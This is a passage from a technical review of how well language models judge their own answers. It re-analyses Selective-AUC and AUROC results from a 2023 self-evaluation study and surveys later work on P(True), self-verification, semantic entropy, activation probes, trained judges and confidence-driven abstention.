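The other metric looks more favourable to self-evaluation. Selective-AUC goes back to the quality-versus-abstention curve that Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used for summaries and translations. In the 2023 experiments quality is simply accuracy. With A(α) for the accuracy that remains after removing the lowest-scoring share α of the answers, the metric is

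$$\text{Selective-AUC} = \int_0^{\alpha_{\max}} A(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

If the scores are random, removing low-scoring answers does not change accuracy on average, so the curve is flat and its area is the overall accuracy times α_max. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, similarly notes that a random ranking has the overall error rate at every coverage.

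This makes it possible to estimate α_max from the published results. For PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, length-normalised likelihood had an AUROC of 50.09%, almost exactly chance. Its accuracy was 52.75% and its Selective-AUC was 42.15, so the ratio of Selective-AUC to accuracy is 0.80. Sequence likelihood on TL;DR, also near chance, gives the same ratio (52.63 to 65.80). The integral therefore probably stops at 80% abstention, perhaps because the few answers left beyond that point make the curve noisy. Ren and colleagues do not give this definition; it is inferred from the numbers.

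On that assumption, we can calculate how a random score and a perfect score would have performed on the same answers. The perfect score has an area of a − a ln a − 0.2, where a is the overall accuracy.

| Setting and score | AUROC | Selective-AUC | Random score | Gain over random | Perfect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM-2, TruthfulQA: hybrid, none of the above | 75.34 | 58.10 | 46.5 | 11.6 | 69.7 |
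| GPT-3, TruthfulQA: hybrid | 51.66 | 58.46 | 57.8 | 0.7 | 75.7 |
| PaLM-2, TL;DR: hybrid, none of the above | 52.05 | 57.55 | 56.6 | 0.9 | 75.2 |

The three Selective-AUC values are within a point of each other. GPT-3 has the highest because more of its answers were correct overall, even though its score ranks answers barely better than chance. PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA gains 11.6 points over a random score, half of what a perfect score would gain, while the other two settings achieve about 5% of the possible gain or less. These fractions closely match what AUROC implies, which gives some support to the 80% limit.

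Dividing the area by 0.8 gives the average accuracy of the remaining answers over abstention rates from zero to 80%. On TruthfulQA, this average is about 73% for PaLM-2, compared with 58% when it answers every question. For GPT-3, the average is 73%, compared with 72% when it answers every question.

Even after a baseline is subtracted, the metric still depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because accuracy affects the possible gain. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports the same problem with a popular alternative, which subtracts the area for a perfect score. A system that abstains benefits from both higher accuracy and better ranking, so Selective-AUC is a reasonable summary of overall performance but a poor test of whether a confidence score works.

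### Self-critique and position bias

Ren and colleagues also had PaLM-2 criticise and revise its TruthfulQA answers before scoring them. With the hybrid score and "None of the above", accuracy rose from 58.14% to 64.50%, or about 52 more truthful answers, but AUROC fell from 75.34% to 72.72%. In their caption to these results, they nevertheless report an improvement in calibration, which is wrong for this score under their own definition of calibration.

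The drop is small enough to be noise, but a real drop would also make sense, because revision should remove the errors that the model can recognise, which are the ones a self-evaluation score can catch. The remaining answers would be harder to rank. Higher accuracy alone would raise the Selective-AUC of a random score from 46.5 to 51.6, so that metric could rise by about five points without any improvement in ranking. Revision looks worthwhile for improving accuracy, but it does not improve a system's decisions about when to abstain.

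Position bias, the preference for certain letters, had little effect. Averaging Sample and Select over all 24 orderings of the list, which took 23 additional prompts, raised PaLM-2's accuracy by only 0.6 points on TruthfulQA and 0.5 on TL;DR. AUROC fell from 53.17% to 52.13% on TruthfulQA and from 46.65% to 43.94% on TL;DR. So position bias does not explain why letter probabilities rank questions badly.

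The last of those values, 43.94%, is about three standard errors below chance. Split probability could produce this pattern, because the best of several good summaries can score lower than one passable summary among three bad ones. AUROC would then fall below 50% even if the model judged each post's summaries well.

### What the labels can support

Could noisy labels have hidden a real ranking gain on TL;DR? Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what labelling errors do to AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

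$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (p + q - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5),$$

where p is the share of "right" labels that are correct and q is the share of "wrong" labels that are correct. Errors of this kind pull every score towards 50% but keep the scores in the same order, as long as p + q is above 1.

As a rough illustration, if p and q are both 0.7134 for the TL;DR labels, the measured AUROC is only 43% as far from 50% as the true AUROC. A score with a true AUROC of 75% would then measure about 61%, well above the hybrid's measured 52%. By the same arithmetic, the true AUROC would be about 55% for the hybrid and about 62% for Sample and Eval with the candidates shown. Noise of this size could hide a modest gain, but not one as large as PaLM-2's on TruthfulQA. For TruthfulQA, p and q between 0.90 and 0.96 would put the hybrid's true AUROC at about 78–82%, so the main positive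 result is, if anything, understated.

This calculation probably overstates the quality of the TL;DR labels. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on comparisons between two summaries of the same post, so a decent summary that lost to a better one became a "Bad" example. AUROC compares summaries of different posts, and the 71.34% figure does not measure how well the reward model makes those comparisons. In the 2022 work on selective generation, human raters scored each summary from 1 to 5. A few hundred such ratings would have made the TL;DR result much easier to interpret.

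Errors that depend on the same thing as the confidence score are more dangerous, because they can change which method appears to win. Santilli and colleagues found that sequence likelihood and several automatic measures of word overlap both penalise long answers, so using those measures to label answers makes likelihood look better than it is. Language models used as judges had the least length bias in their tests and agreed best with people, which supports using GPT-judge. Santilli and colleagues also warn that errors may coincide when the same model both answers and judges. GPT-judge comes from the same family as the GPT-3 model under test, but shared errors would most likely have made GPT-3's self-evaluation look better, and it was still at chance.

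A mismatch between the prompt and the label may matter more. The TruthfulQA prompt asks for answers that are "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", but the label covers only truthfulness. Suppose the model answers "No comment". GPT-judge should label this truthful, but a model that follows the prompt should score it low because it is uninformative. The metric then penalises the model for a sensible score. Truthful but uninformative answers can be common. In the 2021 tests, the most truthful version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. If text-davinci-003 also often gave such answers, this mismatch could explain some of its poor ranking.

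In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues say that self-evaluation scores improve accuracy and correlate better with the overall quality of generated content. The accuracy claim holds fairly well for methods that choose an answer by letter. The correlation claim holds clearly for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, but on TL;DR most self-evaluation scores ranked summaries no better than length-normalised likelihood. For GPT-3, the self-evaluation scores reached only chance level, and likelihood did worse. Ren and colleagues also computed every curve on the same answers they were ranking, and did not fix a threshold on one set of questions and test it on another. The experiments therefore do not establish what error rate a user would see after choosing a threshold, even for PaLM-2 on similar questions.

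## Later experiments on models judging their own answers

The 2023 experiments produced one clearly good ranking result, for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA. The later studies below give some idea of how far that result generalises, although none tested the hybrid score. Most tested P(True) or a similar measure, usually in open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The most capable models they tested include GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all well behind the best models of 2026.

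### Fixed options: self-verification against likelihood

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared self-verification directly with likelihood, using five small open models and questions with fixed options. The model reads the question and the options, and each option i gets a score $s_i$, which is either the sum or the average of its tokens' log-probabilities. The option with the highest score becomes the answer, and its confidence is its share of the total:

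$$c = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

For self-verification, Phalod asked the same model whether the answer chosen by the average was true or false. The table gives AUROC in percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each cell lists the average, self-verification and the sum, in that order.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
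| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 54.7 / 75.9 / 69.3 | 59.0 / 60.8 / 65.9 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 55.7 / 76.5 / 69.3 | 61.1 / 54.8 / 63.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.5 / 88.6 / 75.3 | 59.3 / 66.7 / 74.2 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.4 / 52.5 / 53.7 | 56.2 / 36.3 / 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 51.1 / 46.3 / 53.3 | 61.4 / 49.4 / 57.8 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification beat the average by 21 to 33 points for three of the five models. With the best threshold chosen in hindsight and errors limited to 10%, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the questions using self-verification, 33% using the sum and under 1% using the average.

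However, AUROC exaggerates self-verification's advantage over the sum, because the sum was used to choose a different set of answers, which were probably right more often. For Phi-2, self-verification had the higher AUROC, but its error rate at 50% coverage was 26.8%, compared with 25.3% for the sum. Phalod did not test the obvious combination of choosing an answer by the sum and then verifying it.

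On TruthfulQA, the sum ranked answers better than self-verification for all five models. With a 20% error limit, Qwen-7B could answer 35% of the questions using the sum but under 1% using self-verification, so even the answers that self-verification rated most likely to be correct were often wrong. For three models, self-verification did worse than the average. For one of these, Qwen-1.5B, changing the prompt's opening sentence to present the task as auditing an answer raised self-verification's AUROC from 54.8% to 62.0%.

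The other two, TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model, chose the right answer on only 28% of the ARC questions, which is close to guessing among four options, so they were unlikely to judge those answers well. The DeepSeek model had also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, which this set-up did not allow. Its results may therefore be weak evidence of how reasoning models perform in normal use.

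Better ranking sometimes came with worse calibration. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, self-verification improved AUROC by 33 points over the average but raised ECE from 0.17 to 0.24.

### Free text: broad benchmarks

P(True) has done much worse on free text. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on answers from three older open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B) across four tasks, giving 12 task-model pairs. In RAGTruth, the response must stay within the supplied documents, and human annotators marked the parts that did not. PreciseWikiQA asks for short facts, LongWiki asks for long answers, and NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist, which the model should point out. A larger Llama model judged the answers in these last three tasks.

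The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 51 | 50 | 47 | 42 |
| Sequence likelihood | 64 | 71 | 56 | 67 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 44 | 64 | 57 | 43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 61 | 72 | 62 | 73 |
| Length (longer = less confident) | 69 | 61 | 49 | 70 |

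No score was reliable on every task. The ranking of the 46 scores on one task barely predicted their ranking on another (average rank correlation of about 0.1). Claim-conditioned probability was among the most consistent scores. It considers the other tokens the model might have written at each position and lowers confidence only for those that would contradict the original. Plain sequence likelihood, which needs no extra computation, was slightly ahead of it on RAGTruth and almost level on PreciseWikiQA, but six points behind on each of the other two tasks.

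On average, P(True) performed at or below chance in every task but one, where it was barely above chance. On RAGTruth it was informative only for Llama-2-13B, with an AUROC of 63%, while treating longer responses as less reliable gave 75% for the same model. These results are strong evidence against using P(True) with models of this kind, but weaker evidence about better models, because the models tested had little factual knowledge and answered only 7–13% of PreciseWikiQA questions correctly.

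Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) had earlier found much the same in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They tested two base models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and P(True) was mostly no better than random at question answering. They suggested that the models were too small to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. When they grouped outputs from question answering, translation and summarisation by length, P(True) did worse than random in all seven groups. Sequence likelihood achieved 71% of the possible gain over random for the shortest outputs, but 26% for the longest.

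The two benchmarks are not fully independent, because Agnimo and colleagues based their scores on the LM-Polygraph software. A badly worded P(True) prompt would have worsened the results in both. Scores consistently worse than random also suggest a systematic problem, since a model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones should score around chance.

Vashurin and colleagues also asked instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini, to state their confidence in words or numbers. On free-text questions, agreement among samples was a better guide than either stated confidence or P(True). Stated confidence did best on MMLU, which has fixed options, so self-evaluation again did relatively better in that format.

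### Why likelihood did better than in 2023

In Ren and colleagues' TruthfulQA tests, sequence likelihood ranked answers worse than chance. The later studies differ from theirs in several ways that could explain the better results, but none of the studies isolates the cause.

Fixed options probably explain much of Phalod's result. Suppose four options have total log-probabilities of −8, −12, −13 and −14. The first has a raw probability of only 0.0003, but its share of the four options' combined probability is 0.97 because the others are far less likely. In free text, an answer's raw probability is compared with those of answers to other questions, so an unusual but correct answer scores poorly. Using the share avoids this problem, much as the letter probabilities in Sample and Select do. Averaging over tokens may have done so badly because it shrinks the differences between options, especially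 long ones. If each option here has eight tokens, the averages are −1, −1.5, −1.625 and −1.75, and the first option's share drops to 0.38.

For free text, the labels may matter more. Annotators count a RAGTruth response as wrong if any part of it lacks support, so a longer response has more chances to fail. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses were wrong, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Sequence likelihood gives longer responses lower scores, so it performs better on these labels, which fits the drop from 64% to 44% after length normalisation. On TruthfulQA, where a careful correction is often longer than a misconception, the same penalty probably hurt its performance.

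Response length explains only part of sequence likelihood's performance. Among RAGTruth responses of similar length, sequence likelihood was near or below chance for the two Llama models but reached 64–75% for Mistral. On PreciseWikiQA, it beat length by ten points.

How the system picks an answer could also contribute. Ren and colleagues used likelihood both to choose among four varied samples and to rank the chosen answers, which may have compounded likelihood's bias toward familiar falsehoods. Agnimo and colleagues scored a single response to each question. But Phalod also chose and ranked answers by the same sum, with good results, which makes this explanation less convincing.

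Model size might explain why self-evaluation looks worse by comparison, though not why likelihood improved. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROC of self-verification rose from 76.5% with Qwen-1.5B to 88.6% with Qwen-7B, while the average stayed at about 55.5%. PaLM-2 Large may have been a better judge than the small models in these studies. But size does not guarantee success, since GPT-3's self-evaluation was no better than chance in 2023.

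### Choosing among a model's own samples

Self-evaluation might also improve accuracy by letting a model pick the best of several sampled answers. The 2023 experiments did not compare this with a random pick from the same samples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, made that comparison for 14 models, from the small Phi-3 to GPT-4-turbo. The tasks were maths problems, trivia, TruthfulQA and open-ended requests, all in free text. By their count, asking the model to choose gave no statistically significant improvement in 54 of 56 experiments.

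On TruthfulQA, Jiang and colleagues found an average gain of less than 0.1 percentage points over a random pick. Ren and colleagues' gains of five to six points over length-normalised likelihood may therefore be due in large part to likelihood being a poor way to choose answers. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Jiang and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, which makes samples more alike and leaves less to gain from choosing among them. They also required answers to be both informative and truthful.

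The results for the strongest models are more encouraging than the overall count. For GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and the two versions of LLaMA-3-70B, 14 of the 15 reported differences were positive. That would be unlikely if choosing had no effect, and tests on single datasets can easily miss a small gain. Jiang and colleagues also gave an unreadable choice the score of the worst sample, which would slightly understate the benefit. Still, the gains in accuracy for these four models never exceeded 2.1 percentage points, which is a small improvement for generating several extra answers.

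Jiang and colleagues then made the task easier by replacing wrong samples with obviously wrong ones, such as the correct answer to a different trivia question. With this change, the models' choices beat a random pick by a wide margin. So the models could compare answers, but had trouble telling their own plausible mistakes from correct answers. This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models judge their own samples less well than samples from smaller models.

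Even if a model is bad at choosing the best of its own answers, its scores may still be useful for deciding when to abstain. If every sampled answer is wrong, the model has no correct one to choose, but a low score can still stop the system from answering.

### Confident misconceptions

Abstention is harder when a model is consistently wrong. Semantic entropy, a widely used measure of disagreement among samples, illustrates the problem. The system groups samples that have the same meaning and, with $p_k$ as the probability of group k, computes

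$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

H is 0.69 if the samples split evenly between two answers. If they all repeat the same misconception, H is zero, so the wrong answer looks certain.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. They gave models right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart using the activations. On four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B, the classifiers had an AUROC of 80–94%, compared with 44–64% for P(True) and 55–60% for semantic entropy. A simpler rule worked about as well. It averages the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then checks which average a new answer's activations are closer to.

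These small models contain information about correctness that barely shows in their replies. But the comparison favours the classifiers, because they were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers and P(True) had no such training. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA transferred badly, with average AUROCs of 39–66% on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised these averages to 73–91% for the five instruction-tuned models. The test also put semantic entropy at a disadvantage by using supplied answers, since semantic entropy gives one score per question and cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Cho and colleagues leave open whether the classifiers would work on the models' own answers.

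On the three datasets that don't focus on misconceptions, which cover science, common sense and fact-checking, Qwen2-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 93–95%, about the same as the activation-based rule. This is among the best results for P(True) in any of these studies, though judging supplied answers is probably easier for a model than judging its own. Not every model fails on misconceptions, since PaLM-2 reached about 74% on its own TruthfulQA answers.

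### Training a model to judge

Training may help when prompting alone does not produce a good judgement. Google Research's *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs* describes a 2023 method that leaves the original model unchanged and adds two small sets of trainable parameters. The first set adapts the model to a question-answering task. The model then generates several likely answers to each training question, and the system labels them right or wrong by their word overlap with the reference answer. The second set learns to predict those labels. The final confidence score combines this learned judgement with the answer's likelihood.

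On CoQA's free-text questions, ASPIRE raised AUROC for open OPT models from 51.3% with the baselines to 80.3%. On TriviaQA, P(True) gave the 30-billion-parameter OPT model little benefit, and a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model with ASPIRE did better at selective prediction. For these models, training on the task mattered more than size. Unlike prompting for a one-token reply, ASPIRE requires a set of labelled answers and access to the model's weights. Labelling answers by word overlap is also risky when the score includes likelihood, because Santilli and colleagues found a length bias in both.

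Later work suggests that a little training can greatly improve how well models judge their own answers. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained two small base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, to predict how GPT-5.4 would rate their free-text answers on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, each from 0 to 9. Training alternates between two phases. The first uses reinforcement learning to reward both good answers and accurate predictions. The second trains the model on GPT-5.4's actual ratings and computes the loss only on the tokens that state the predicted ratings, so it does not train the answers directly.

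The whole process used only 160 distinct examples. Agreement with GPT-5.4's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on one benchmark of user requests and from 0.70 to 0.75 on another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base models already had most of the ability. This fits the good results Kadavath and colleagues got after adding examples to the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues call this agreement "calibration", but it measures how closely the model predicts another model's ratings. A false answer that GPT-5.4 rates highly should get a high predicted rating. Agreement can also be fairly high when most answers get middling ratings and the model predicts middling ratings for all of them, although the training method discourages this. A test of abstention would need to measure the AUROC of the predicted ratings against independent labels of correctness.

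### Whether models act on their confidence

All the methods so far apply an external threshold to a score. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence without one when they can choose to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave 1,000 factual questions with four options to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They first recorded the probability of each model's chosen option, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. To see what predicted abstention, they fitted

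$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D),$$

where C is confidence from the first round, D is a measure of the question's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the alternatives they tested, which included the question's topic and how easily a search could find relevant text. The confidence that models stated when asked also helped to predict abstention, even though it was worse than the option probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

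The fifth option resembles "None of the above" in Ren and colleagues' method, so this result gives some support to using that option's probability as a warning. The experiment also shows the danger of letting the model decide whether to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar tendency to avoid "none of the above".

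Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations while it answered, to get causal evidence. They took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and computed the average difference in activations between the two sets. Gemma abstained less often when they added this difference to its activations and more often when they subtracted it. Based on a statistical analysis, they attribute most of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and the option to abstain. But they had selected the questions by how strongly Gemma preferred an answer to abstaining, so the difference in activations may partly represent willingness to abstain rather than confidence in the answer.
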